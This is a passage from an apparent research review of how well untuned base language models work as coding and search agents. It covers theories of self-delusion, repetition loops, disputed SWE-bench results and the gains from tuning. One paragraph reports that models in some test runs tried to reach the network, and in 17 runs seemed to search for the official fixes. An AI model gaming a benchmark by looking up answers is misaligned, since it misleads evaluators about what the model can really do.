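The score is the share of runs that produce a non-empty patch multiplied by the share of those patches that are correct. If MiMo had produced patches as often as Qwen and its patches had stayed as accurate, it would have solved about 48% of runs. That estimate is probably too high, because the runs in which MiMo produced no patch may have been on harder tasks. The same selection may explain some of MiMo's precision, but not all of it, since MiMo also solved more runs in total (126 against 99).

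Literal repetition accounts for at most 24 of MiMo's 101 empty patches and 9 of Qwen's 73, because the harness stopped only that many runs for repetition. The rest must have come from early submissions, searches that ran out of steps, or other causes that the published counts don't separate.

Both models were also poor at responding to failed tests. On the full benchmark, Qwen actively tested its work in 85.9% of runs and MiMo in 76.8%, but after a failed test they made a valid new edit only 31.8% and 28.3% of the time, respectively. Both edit rates are much higher after post-training.

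### Taking a guess for knowledge

According to one theory, some of these failures would remain even in a perfect predictor of text. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyse what they call auto-suggestive delusions. People who write text often know things that the text leaves out, so a good predictor learns to infer this hidden knowledge from their actions. When the predictor chooses an action itself, the choice isn't based on that knowledge, but the predictor still treats the action as evidence of it.

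Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, illustrate this with a stock trader. The trader can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall, buys or sells accordingly, and always makes a profit. A model learns from records that show the trades and the profits but not the trader's information. If rises and falls are equally common, the model correctly gives buying a probability of one half. It also learns that a profit follows every purchase:

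P(profit | buy) = 1.

This prediction is correct about the trader. When the model trades by sampling its own actions, it buys at random, so the chance of a profit is one half, but it still predicts a profit with certainty.

Ortega and colleagues write do(a) for an action a that the model chose itself. Let θ be the hidden fact and o the observation that follows. Then

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a),

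P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The first line is correct when someone else chose the action. The second line, for the model's own action, leaves out P(a | θ), the evidence an informed person's choice would provide. A language model that reads its own output back as ordinary text uses the first line in both cases.

Their slot machine example shows how this can produce a loop. One of five machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the records picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that imitates the expert tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss alone should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third of what they were (0.25 / 0.75). But the model also treats its own choice as the expert's, which multiplies the odds by six (0.6 / 0.1). Together, the two updates double the odds,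 so a losing attempt makes the model more likely to try the same machine again.

In one of the sample runs, the model chose machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. The model settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs of this kind. In three runs that used the second formula, it was mostly choosing the best machine by the end.

How much this fault matters depends on the observations. If they reveal the hidden fact, the model's own action adds no evidence, and Ortega and colleagues expect little harm. Shell output often does reveal it. After a "no such file" error, for example, the model's confidence in the command should make no difference. Some commands reveal less. Suppose a model edits `slug.py` with `sed` before reading it, guessing at the line to replace. In most text, someone who writes such an exact pattern has the file open. Since `sed`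 prints nothing whether or not the pattern matches, the model may take its guess as correct and continue as if the bug were fixed.

### Avoiding plans that need several good moves

Douglas and colleagues describe a related fault, which they call predictor-policy incoherence, where the hidden fact is how well the author of the actions will play later. They explain it with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses.

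A model learns from players who choose at random, so all eight sequences are equally likely. To make it play well, its user asks for the moves that go with a win:

| Sequence | Probability | Chance of a win | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three diamonds | 1/8 | 1 | 1/8 |
| A diamond first, a heart later | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| A heart first | 4/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The products add up to 3/8, so

P(diamond first | reward) = (1/8) / (3/8) = 1/3.

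The model therefore opens with a heart two thirds of the time. This prediction is accurate, since most random players who won opened with a heart, but it is a bad way to play. After a first diamond, this model would always choose two more and win. Its opening move reflects how a random player would finish the game, although the model would finish it perfectly. It wins two thirds of its games, when it could win all of them by always opening with a diamond.

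Retraining the model on its own winning games helps. A first diamond now always leads to a win, and a first heart does so only half the time, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of a first diamond, raising its probability from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process approaches an optimal policy in any finite game of fixed length that ends in a win or a loss, if the first model gives every move a nonzero probability.

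Retraining removes the delusion more directly. Training the trading model on its own trades and their real results lowers its predicted chance of a profit to one half, because half of its purchases lose money. It still can't predict which shares will rise. Neither more records of the expert nor a larger model would correct the prediction, because the original model already predicted those records as well as possible.

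### The experiments on small games

Douglas and colleagues tested both claims with small networks that they describe as Decision Transformers. These sequence models learn from games labeled with their results, then generate moves for a chosen result.

To test for delusions, the researchers used a padlock with 15 switches. Ten had the same correct setting in every game, and five had a random one. The experts in the training data knew the whole code. The model could learn only the ten fixed settings, but it also learned that the lock opens after an expert finishes with the last switches, so it predicted success far too confidently after its own guesses. Retraining on the model's own games, with the failures marked as failures, cut the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions and the true chances (zero when the two match) from 1.39 to 0.18.

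The model opened 17.1% of the locks, up from 16.3%. So a model can become much less overconfident without succeeding much more often. Expert data still helped, since a model trained only on random moves opened 0.05% of the locks.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained the model on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, then asked it for winning moves against a random opponent. With a draw counted as half a win, its average score when playing first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then 0.83 over two rounds of retraining on its own games. The measure of incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. This doesn't contradict the proof, which guarantees coherence only in the limit, but the experiment did not show that incoherence had gone away.

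### Which failures would the theory predict?

Repeated actions are the best match, since the slot machine example produces them directly. But they also have simpler explanations, because language models get stuck repeating themselves even in plain text, where there is no environment to be wrong about. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) sorts the proposed causes into repetition in the training text and circuits in the network that copy earlier text. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that each repeat then makes the next more likely.

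Models also copy actions from their history. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Gemma 2 models a slot machine game with a history of random choices that repeated one action many times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, however little it paid, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time. Copying seems a better explanation for this than delusion. Delusion could produce the small model's behaviour if the model took the frequent action for an expert's favourite, but delusion persists even in a perfect predictor, so it shouldn't shrink this much with size. Reinforcement learning on the small model's own choices roughly halved the bias when the history contained few repeats (from 70% to 35%), which is consistent with both explanations.

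*Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) found fewer action loops when the model's observations were less reliable, which also favours copying as the explanation. The theory of delusions suggests there should be more loops, since a model with poor observations should rely more on its own actions. Copying fits the result better because noise makes the record less repetitive, which gives the model less to copy.

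Short context is a third possible cause. A single observation in the Tencent tests could be several times longer than the 8,000-token texts the model had trained on by the end of its second stage. A model that can't take its earlier commands into account may well repeat them. Loops became much less common in the third stage, when the developers lengthened the context to 32,000 tokens. They also added records of agents at work in that stage, so the effect of context alone is unknown. Forgetting isn't the only cause of loops, at least in tuned agents, because *DeLoop* reports that loops persisted even with summaries designed to preserve past actions.

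The agent records could have helped in a way that fits the theory. An agent usually knows little about a repository beyond what its transcript contains, while a person writing a tutorial knows much more. An action in complete agent records is therefore weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, and the model could learn to trust it less. This would not work if the developers kept only successful runs, because guesses in those runs turn out right far more often than they normally would, as with the stock trader's purchases.

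The theory only partly explains early submission. Delusion is a natural explanation when the model submits after a blind edit. But a model that submits before making any edit has no action to misread, unless it has already written a thought claiming that the bug is fixed. A simpler explanation is that the prompt mentions submitting, so the model has a small chance of doing it on every turn. If that chance is 5%, a model that explores for ten turns has about a 40% chance of submitting during them. The harness matters too, even for tuned models. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found that removing planning from a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron raised the share of failed runs that never found the right file from 56.3% to 73.8%, and links the increase to runs that ended too early.

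Endless searching looks like incoherence, in which a model picks each step as if a typical author from its training data would take the later ones. Reading another file is safe, while an edit helps only if the later steps go well. If most of those authors finish badly after an early edit, the model might put the edit off even when it could finish well itself. But a run without an edit can't succeed, so a model that is really predicting successful runs should edit eventually. Incoherence therefore explains delay better than it explains never editing. This explanation also assumes that the model is conditioned on success, but in a harness the task description and a competent prefix are only weak evidence that the run will succeed. That prefix probably consists mostly of searching and reading, so a model that simply continues the pattern would search too.

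Loops in tuned models are another reason to doubt that the theory is a full explanation, since post-training often includes practice on the model's own outputs. *TIDE* (2026) measured a loop rate of 32.0% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct in a simple grid game. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), two models made the same call at least three times in a row in 12.4% and 28.9% of runs. These models may have had too little practice of the right kind, or their loops may have another cause.

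### An experiment on a language model

Douglas and colleagues named testing on a full-scale language model as the next step, but there seems to be no published test of either fault on one. Some recent work comes close to such a test. Sinha and colleagues show how to edit a record and measure the effect, but in their task no information is hidden from the model. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that agents may trust optimistic forecasts of their own actions, but it does not test why the forecasts are optimistic.

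A direct test could use a repository in which a coin toss decides whether `slugify` is in `text.py` or `slug.py`. A base model writes a command to search one of the files. Before the harness returns any output, the experimenter measures the probability that the model gives to a match. The true probability is 50%. If the model gives 90%, it is too confident, though perhaps only because most commands in its training data succeed. To check this, the experimenter would repeat the test with a note in the record that a script had chosen at random which file to search. If the probability then fell towards 50%, the excess probably came from treating the command as the choice of someone who knew where `slugify` was.

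The same approach could separate the causes of loops. Starting from records in which the model has begun to repeat itself, the experimenter would change one thing at a time and count how often the model repeats the action again:

| Change to the record | Delusion | Copying | Short context |
|---|---|---|---|
| A note that a script chose the earlier commands at random | Fewer repeats | No change | No change |
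| Earlier commands reworded to do the same thing differently | No change | Fewer repeats | No change |
| Long, irrelevant output removed | Little change | Little change | Fewer repeats |

The note needs a control of equal length that leaves out who chose the commands, because any new text may break a loop. The experimenter should count commands by what they do, since `cat slug.py` and `cat ./slug.py` are the same action. Counting this way matters even more if the experimenter also tries a sampling method such as the one in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), which makes the model less likely to continue a passage it has already written. With that method, a model that was only copying text should move on, while one that had settled on the wrong file would probably find another way to open it.

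To test for incoherence, the experimenter could take a run that is stuck searching and prefill the start of an edit. If the model often went on to solve the task, it had been avoiding a plan it could carry out, though this alone wouldn't show why. A second test could compare prompts that open with demonstrations by either a strong or a weak agent, both editing at the same step. If incoherence is the cause, the model should edit earlier after the strong agent's demonstrations, because a competent author is more likely to finish well. A model that copies only the pattern of actions should edit equally early in both cases.

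Retraining would be the most expensive test. One copy of the base model would train on its own runs, including failures, and another would train on the same number of successful runs by a stronger agent. Both copies would learn the format, but the theory predicts that only the first would stop being overconfident about its guesses.

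## How well do base models do on whole agentic tasks, and why do reports disagree?

Two papers from October 2026 tested base models on SWE-bench Verified and got nearly opposite results. Qin and colleagues at Tencent ran six open models, all of which fixed some of the bugs, and the best fixed almost 40%. Yu and colleagues at NVIDIA also ran six, and five of them fixed none.

Evaluators used to give base models much smaller tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a software task can take a person before a model fails at it half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) extended these estimates back to 2019 by testing GPT-2 and davinci-002, an OpenAI base model that stood in for the original GPT-3 (Appendix C.3 describes each model's set-up). They wrote 66 single-step tasks that take a person between 1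 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script from a list of four file names, and put GPT-2's limit at two seconds. A model can answer such a question in one continuation, without the loop of commands and observations that a repository repair requires.

### Eight attempts at every task

Qin and colleagues used three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified; Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks; and BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 research questions that an agent answers by searching documents. They ran SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses, SWE-agent and OpenHands, and adapted both to the mixed Markdown and XML format with a three-step reference prefix. Each model attempted every task eight times. The table below gives pass@1, pass@8 and the number of tasks solved in all eight attempts.

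| Base model | SWE-bench, SWE-agent | SWE-bench, OpenHands | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38% / 24.20% / 0 | 4.00% / 14.40% / 0 | 13.76% / 20.22% / 5 | 17.36% / 32.89% / 29 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85% / 46.60% / 16 | 32.95% / 55.40% / 51 | 19.80% / 30.34% / 10 | 20.53% / 34.94% / 54 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23% / 56.20% / 67 | 39.23% / 61.80% / 69 | 26.69% / 44.94% / 11 | 26.31% / 43.01% / 97 |
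| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.12% / 23.00% / 0 | 4.67% / 18.20% / 0 | 12.50% / 20.22% / 4 | 14.64% / 30.72% / 20 |
| GLM-4.5 | 15.97% / 41.40% / 4 | 19.73% / 44.80% / 11 | 16.01% / 33.71% / 6 | 23.34% / 37.47% / 80 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.70% / 59.40% / 82 | 37.52% / 60.80% / 70 | 25.84% / 41.57% / 10 | 29.44% / 46.51% / 125 |

Pass@8 is useful when someone can check the results and keep the good ones, while the last number measures how much the model does reliably.

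Pass@1 isn't enough because it doesn't show how a model's successes are spread across tasks. In SWE-agent, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had a pass@1 of 34.23%. Over eight attempts per task, it solved 56.2% of the tasks at least once (pass@8) and 67 of them every time, so it fixes some bugs almost without fail but didn't fix many others at all. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass@8 would have been about 96.5%, and it most likely wouldn't have solved any task all eight times.

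The two weakest models did not reach that reliability on SWE-bench Verified. Their pass@8 was more than three times their pass@1, and neither fixed the same bug in all eight runs. But the same two models answered 20 and 29 BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly in every run, so a base model's reliability depends on the kind of task as well as on the model.

Scores also depend on the harness. Switching from SWE-agent to OpenHands raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by 11 points and lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's by 3, even though the format and the length of the prefix stayed the same. The ranking of the six models changed little, with two pairs of adjacent models swapping positions.

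Very little of this success can come from looking up the official fixes online. Qin and colleagues searched the commands in 24,000 runs and found that models tried to reach the network in 144 runs and seemed to be looking for a solution in 17 of those. Counting those 17 runs as failures would lower any model's pass@1 by at most 0.23 points. The models could still have read some of the fixes during pretraining, since the repositories are public. That might inflate the scores at both companies, but it can't explain why the same weights score differently in the two tests.

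### Five zeros at NVIDIA

Yu and colleagues gave six base models only the task statement. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base solved 20.2% of the tasks and the other five solved 0.0%. The researchers conclude that end-to-end tests can't rank base models. They consider Qwen's score misleading because its post-trained version ranks only fourth among the six.

A score of 20.2% is exactly 101 tasks out of 500, so the team probably made one attempt per task. If so, each score of zero means 500 failed attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.6%. Eight attempts per task might have produced a few successes, but hardly enough to compare with the Tencent results.

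The same five models did much better when they had less of the task to do. In the NVIDIA test that starts just before the decisive edit, each model made eight attempts from each of 98 recorded runs on SWE-bench Verified:

| Base model | From the task statement, pass@1 | From just before the decisive edit, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.0% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0% | 63.3% |
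| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0.0% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.2% | 52.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.0% | 41.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.0% | 18.4% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable because in the second, the tasks were selected, and the model got eight attempts instead of one and started from a finished investigation. But a model that couldn't write a repair, or could never produce a readable command, would have scored close to zero in both. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base must therefore have failed mostly at getting started, investigating the bug, or keeping to the format without a long record to imitate.

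The prompts may have differed too. In the second test, the bridge added its prefill and its request for an edit. Yu and colleagues don't say whether the models had the same help in the first test, when they ran from the task statement. If the first test lacked the prefill, the models could have scored zero mainly because of formatting.

### The one model in both tests

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is the only model that both teams ran on complete tasks. It scored 20.2% in NVIDIA's tests, and 34.2% and 39.2% in Tencent's two harnesses.

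The reference prefix could explain most of the difference between the NVIDIA and SWE-agent results. On the 100 tasks that Qin and colleagues used to test the prefix, Qwen scored 24.0% without one. The sample seems representative, because with the usual three-step prefix the model scored 33.0% on it and 34.2% on the full benchmark. Without a prefix, the two teams' results differ by about 4 points, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size. This test was not run in OpenHands, so the higher score there remains unexplained.

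The transcript format had an even larger effect within the Tencent tests, where Qwen solved 4.3% of the tasks in JSON. NVIDIA's format evidently suited Qwen much better. In the tests that began from recorded runs of SWE-bench Verified, NVIDIA's agent read its commands from Markdown-style fenced code blocks. If the end-to-end test used the same agent, its format was closest to Tencent's pure Markdown, in which Qwen scored 21.7% with a prefix. Format could then also explain some of the gap, and the prefix less of it.

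The Tencent harness's recovery hints may also have raised the score, but Qin and colleagues never tested them separately. Any gain from the hints should be part of the remaining 4 points, unless another difference between the harnesses cancelled it out.

The scores may also differ because of how the harness treats unsubmitted work, which neither paper discusses. In SWE-agent, Qwen explicitly submitted its work in 20.6% of runs but solved the task in 34.2%. Over 13% of its runs must have passed the tests without an explicit submission, so the harness was evidently grading whatever the model had left in the repository. Had it graded only submitted work, Qwen could not have scored above 20.6%, which is close to its 20.2% at NVIDIA, though this may be a coincidence. In the tests that started from a recorded run, Yu and colleagues did collect a model's edits when it ran out of steps. They don't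 state the rule for the end-to-end test, but their logs would show whether unsubmitted work was graded.

The two papers hardly disagree about this model. It solves between a fifth and a quarter of the tasks without a prefix, and about a third or more with a short one. Yu and colleagues draw their general conclusion about base models from the other five models.

### Do the other models differ, or only the tests?

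Qin and colleagues ran no DeepSeek or Nemotron model, so there is no direct comparison for the five scores of zero. Model size doesn't explain those scores, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base has 284 billion parameters, about eight times as many as the Qwen model that outscored it.

Some independent evidence suggests that this DeepSeek model has trouble starting from a prompt without examples. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, from Yandex, leaves it out of a comparison on difficult maths and programming problems, given without examples, because its scores stayed close to zero in every setting tried. With examples, it solved 80.7% of the maths problems in MATH-500 and 38.1% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base solved 51.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems on the first attempt without any examples. An issue statement without examples would put DeepSeek at the same disadvantage.

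This explanation doesn't work for every model. Nemotron-3-Super's base version solved 34.7% of the same LiveCodeBench problems without examples, so it can evidently start on a self-contained problem, but it fixed no bugs in NVIDIA's end-to-end test. It may have failed at the tool format or at one of the many later steps, and the published score doesn't show which.

Yu and colleagues suggest that Qwen did better because it was more familiar with text in the format of an agent's run. That is plausible, but a model without this familiarity can still score above zero. One Tencent checkpoint, saved before its developers added any agent trajectories to the training data, solved 10.15% of the tasks in the Tencent harness with a three-step prefix. Familiarity also doesn't guarantee a high score. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that GLM-4.5's developers included synthetic agent trajectories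 in mid-training. GLM-4.5's base model still did worse on SWE-bench Verified than the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

These five models most likely scored zero because they needed more help to begin than the task statement gave them. Gemma 4's results roughly indicate what they might do with that help. In the NVIDIA test that started before the decisive edit, Gemma 4 solved 31.6% of tasks within eight attempts, less than any of the five except Nemotron-3-Nano, but it still reached a pass@8 of 23.0% in Tencent's version of SWE-agent. The two DeepSeek models and the larger Nemotrons would probably do at least as well in Tencent's version, provided they can investigate a bug and not just repair it. Running DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base in that harness, with and without the prefix, would test this.

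### Nine checkpoints of one model

Comparisons between companies' models can't isolate the effect of training data, because the models differ in many other ways. Comparing Tencent's nine checkpoints comes closer, because they all come from one training run of a 30-billion-parameter model. Qin and colleagues tested each checkpoint on all 500 tasks, with eight runs per task and the same prefixes.

The run had five stages. In each of the first four, the team saved one checkpoint after two thirds of the stage's tokens and another at the end. The last two columns show how many percentage points each score gained between those two checkpoints. The conventional score combines many standard tests of knowledge, maths, reasoning and code.

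| Stage | Main change | Length of training texts | Gain in pass@1 on SWE-bench | Gain in conventional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General pretraining | 8,000 tokens | +2.23 | +0.25 |
| 2 | Question-and-answer and instruction data | 8,000 tokens | +0.73 | +2.31 |
| 3 | Agent trajectories | 32,000 tokens | +4.35 | +0.09 |
| 4 | Longer texts | 128,000 tokens | +1.10 | −0.13 |

Late in the first and third stages, the model kept improving as an agent while its conventional score barely moved, so developers who watched only that score might have stopped training too soon. The smaller gains in the second and fourth stages are less certain, because chance differences between runs could explain much of them. The agent score rose even in the first stage, when the data had neither instructions nor agent trajectories.

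The second stage's instruction data taught the model more about keeping to the format than about fixing bugs. The share of readable turns rose from 88.81% to 99.41%, but the model still solved only 10.15% of the tasks. The score jumped in the third stage, to 22.95% after two thirds of the tokens and 27.30% at the end. The last two stages raised it to 29.95% and then 30.65%.

More frequent patches explain only part of that jump from 10.15% to 27.30%. The share of runs that produced an applicable patch rose from 36.33% to 63.88%, a factor of about 1.8. The share of applicable patches that solved the task also rose, from 28% at the end of the second stage to 43% one stage later, a factor of about 1.5. Multiplied together, the two factors account for the whole increase.

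Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the third stage changed the context length at the same time as it added agent trajectories. No checkpoint had only one of these changes, and either could plausibly have caused the improvement. A model can learn from trajectories how one step follows from the last, including what to do after an error. Longer texts train it to use information from far back, and a run of thirty steps can easily exceed 8,000 tokens. The team ran the earlier checkpoint with YaRN, which rescales a model's position encoding so that it can read longer texts than it was trained on. YaRN lets the checkpoint process a long run but doesn't replace training on texts of that length. The third stage also gave the model more training of every kind, which could also have helped.

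The later stages don't resolve this. When the developers increased the length from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, with trajectories still in the data, the score rose by only 2.65 points. So length beyond 32,000 tokens seems to matter little on these tasks, but the increase from 8,000 to 32,000 could still have mattered.

To separate the effect of the trajectories from that of the longer context, Tencent would have to train four copies of the second-stage checkpoint on equal numbers of tokens, with and without trajectories at each context length. The existing records allow a check without further training. If the third-stage checkpoint is also far ahead on tasks where both checkpoints' runs stayed below 8,000 tokens, the longer context can't be the main reason for its lead.

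### Agent data before post-training

Other developers have varied the agent data more deliberately. Su and colleagues at Alibaba built AgentFounder, a model meant for web research, by continuing the pretraining of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on about 300 billion tokens of agent data and related reasoning text.

Running real searches for so much data would have been too expensive, so the researchers had language models write only a plan and a first tool call for each question, without executing the call. They also reused recorded runs. At each step, a language model proposed alternatives to the agent's action. The training text listed all the options, stated which one the agent had chosen, and continued with the real result. Each text ended by stating whether the run had succeeded. Keeping failed runs in the data, marked as failures, should reduce the overconfidence that comes from training only on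 successes.

Su and colleagues measured how much AgentFounder's extra pretraining helped after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned its base model and the original Qwen model on each of three datasets, then tested them on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent web searching. AgentFounder scored 4.5, 11.3 or 14.3 points higher, depending on the fine-tuning data.

Their smaller tests are also relevant to the Tencent puzzle. Training on about 50 billion tokens of agent data, with texts of up to 32,000 tokens, raised the BrowseComp score from 26.9% to 31.4%. The original Qwen model could already read texts of that length, so longer context wasn't the reason. A second stage, which used complete records of up to 128,000 tokens instead of cutting them off, raised the score to 35.5%. Both agent data and longer texts seem to have helped here, but these were tuned models answering research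 questions, and the first gain may have come partly from the additional training itself.

*MidTool* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares different parts of a 20.3-billion-token mixture of agent data for mid-training. The mixture contains web pages, PDFs and code about software tools, along with two kinds of synthetic data. The first kind is exercises and example runs that language models made from documents, and the second is runs based on the definitions of real tools. The table shows how Qwen3-4B-Base did after mid-training on different parts of the mixture and then the same fine-tuning. BFCL is the test of function calls described earlier, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company.

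| Mid-training data | BFCL, overall | BFCL, multi-turn | τ²-Bench, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 15.5% | 8.5% |
| General mixture of about 20 billion tokens | 43.1% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| MidTool's documents and code only | 42.3% | 13.9% | 7.3% |
| The same, plus runs written from tool definitions | 47.6% | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| The same, plus exercises and runs written from documents | 44.7% | 21.0% | 9.0% |
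| Full mixture | 50.3% | 26.6% | 12.2% |

Training on text about tools helped the model no more than training on general text. Training on runs based on tool definitions improved its tool calls but halved its customer service score. Only the full mixture clearly improved every score in the table. Its size may have contributed, since it was the largest of MidTool's variants, but the general mixture had about as many tokens and did much worse.

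The team also tested the models on live tool servers in several areas, and the benefits did not extend to web search, where every version scored zero. Jiang and colleagues conclude that long searches need their own training data. That conclusion fits the much larger effect of AgentFounder's data, which was made for such searches. The result also suggests that an evaluator can't judge a base model's agent abilities from one area.

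The Yandex developers report a bigger jump on software tasks. Their final pretraining stage combined long reasoning traces with agent trajectories, and they applied the same initial fine-tuning to the checkpoints from before and after it. The earlier checkpoint then solved 31.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the later one solved 54.2%. In separate experiments, adding the software-engineering data raised the score by 7 points on SweProxy, an internal benchmark, and by 3 points on their SWE evaluation. Both gains are much smaller than the 23-point jump, so the reasoning traces, the other agent data, or the combination probably account for most of it.

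All three teams measured the effect of their agent data only after tuning. Their results show that such data prepares a model to gain more from post-training, but they don't show how well the same model would have done as an agent before tuning. The Tencent checkpoints are the best available evidence on that question.

### What a base model of 2026 has not practised

A current base model may have been trained on many agent runs, including some generated during post-training. Yandex added trajectories from its own reinforcement learning runs to its pretraining data, and Su et al. reused runs that colleagues had discarded during earlier post-training. Such a base model was trained partly on data produced by post-training, even though it hasn't been post-trained itself.

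These runs also come in different formats. Yandex stores them in a chat template and recommends keeping that template for later training. Jiang and colleagues use a plain chat layout without special tokens. Evaluators who don't know which format a developer used should therefore try several before recording a score of zero.

Base models lack practice at acting for themselves. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next step of runs that other agents have already completed. It doesn't take the step, see what follows, and get a reward if the task succeeds. Such practice could teach it to do reliably what it can already do some of the time, and repeated runs suggest how large that gap is. In SWE-agent, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base fixed 281 of the 500 bugs at least once but only 67 of them every time.

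## How much more can the same weights do after tuning?

Post-training gives a model that practice, and its score usually rises a great deal. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a checkpoint scores in a harness with its weights unchanged and what the same checkpoint scores after tuning:

gap = S(tuned weights, h₂, k) − S(original weights, h₁, k).

Here S is the share of tasks solved, k is the number of attempts at each task, and h₁ and h₂ are the harnesses, including any prefix, hints and limit on steps. An evaluator has to choose k and the harnesses, as well as how much to tune the model and on what data. A checkpoint therefore has no single elicitation gap. Published scores for one Qwen model on one benchmark give gaps from 3 to 49 points.

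### Two early measurements

In the 2022 ReAct experiments, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters on 3,000 runs that had ended in a correct answer. On HotpotQA, ReAct's mix of thoughts and actions was the worst of four methods when these models were only prompted, and the best after fine-tuning. Each tuned model also beat an untuned model about eight times its size, whichever prompting method the larger model used. The 8-billion-parameter model beat the 62-billion-parameter one, and the 62-billion-parameter model beat the 540-billion-parameter one.

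The training runs probably came from the largest model, since the smaller ones did so badly when prompted. If so, the smaller models were also learning from a stronger one, and the gap includes whatever they learned from it. Tuning helped much less when it trained the models to answer without looking anything up. Yao and colleagues suggest that this mostly makes a model memorise facts, while training on searches teaches it how to find them.

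In March 2024, METR published a test of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming puzzles, server repairs and research questions. METR ran the base version and the version released in June 2023 in the same basic harness, which read actions from plain text and offered only Bash and Python. The base model, which had a demonstration in its prompt, scored 5±2%, and the released version scored 30±6% (95% confidence intervals). A better harness, with more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions, added only another 8 points, which could be due to chance.

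The base score is probably too low, because METR spent only a day or two on prompting the base model and expected more work to raise its score and shrink the gap. Such work can matter a lot. In the Tencent tests, changing the notation alone raised a base model's score from 4% to 33%, a larger factor than the one between METR's two scores. The choice of tasks probably also widened the gap, because METR included some groups of tasks only after an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo, a later tuned model, had solved at least one task in the group.

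### Six scores for one model

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is the best current example, because two teams tested it on SWE-bench Verified before and after tuning.

| Weights | Test | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | NVIDIA, from the task statement | 20.2% |
| Base | Tencent, adapted SWE-agent with a three-step prefix | 34.23% |
| Tuned on 70,000 examples | Tencent, SWE-agent | 37.47% |
| Tuned on 16.8 billion tokens | NVIDIA | 61.2% |
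| Released model | Tencent, original SWE-agent | 49.40% |
| Released model | Publicly reported score, cited by NVIDIA | 69.2% |

The base and released scores given by Yu and colleagues are 49.0 points apart, while those measured by Qin and colleagues are 15.2 points apart. Both pairs compare the same two sets of weights on the same benchmark. The larger gap splits into three steps:

49.0 = 14.0 + 15.2 + 19.8.

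The first step is the difference between the two base scores, the second is the gap that Tencent measured, and the third is the difference between the two scores for the released model. The weights change only in the second step, so the other 33.8 points, more than two thirds of the total, come from running the same weights under different conditions.

Tuning may add more than 15 points, because Tencent's test gave the base model an advantage and may have held the released model back.

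A base model can outscore its lightly tuned version if the two run in different harnesses. In OpenHands, the Qwen base model scored 39.23%, higher than its lightly tuned version scored in SWE-agent. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, moving the base model from SWE-agent to OpenHands raised its score by 11.1 points, while light tuning within SWE-agent raised it by 2.8.

### Help for only one side

An ideal comparison would give each version of the model a harness that suits it, and give neither any help with the task. The published comparisons depart from this in several ways, which push the measured gap in different directions:

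| Condition | Effect on the models | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reference prefix for the base model | Helps the base model | Too small |
| Recovery hints for the base model | Probably help the base model | Probably too small |
| A harness that doesn't suit the released model | Hurts the released model | Too small |
| A tight limit on steps for both | Probably hurts the tuned model more | Probably too small |
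| Little work on the base model's prompt | Hurts the base model | Too large |
| A developer's own score for the released model | Probably helps the released model | Probably too large |

Only the prefix's effect has a known size. On the sample of 100 tasks, removing the prefix lowered Qwen's base score to 24.0% and MiMo-V2.5's to 28.0%. With these lower scores, the gap to Tencent's score for the released model would be about 25 points for Qwen instead of 15, and 46 for MiMo instead of 36. These gaps are rough because the released models ran on all 500 tasks.

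The prefix also explains why light tuning seems to help Qwen so little. The tuned version apparently ran without a prefix, so it is fairer to compare it with 24.0%, which makes the gain about 13 points rather than 3. By this estimate, three steps from another model's run helped about two thirds as much as fine-tuning on 70,000 examples.

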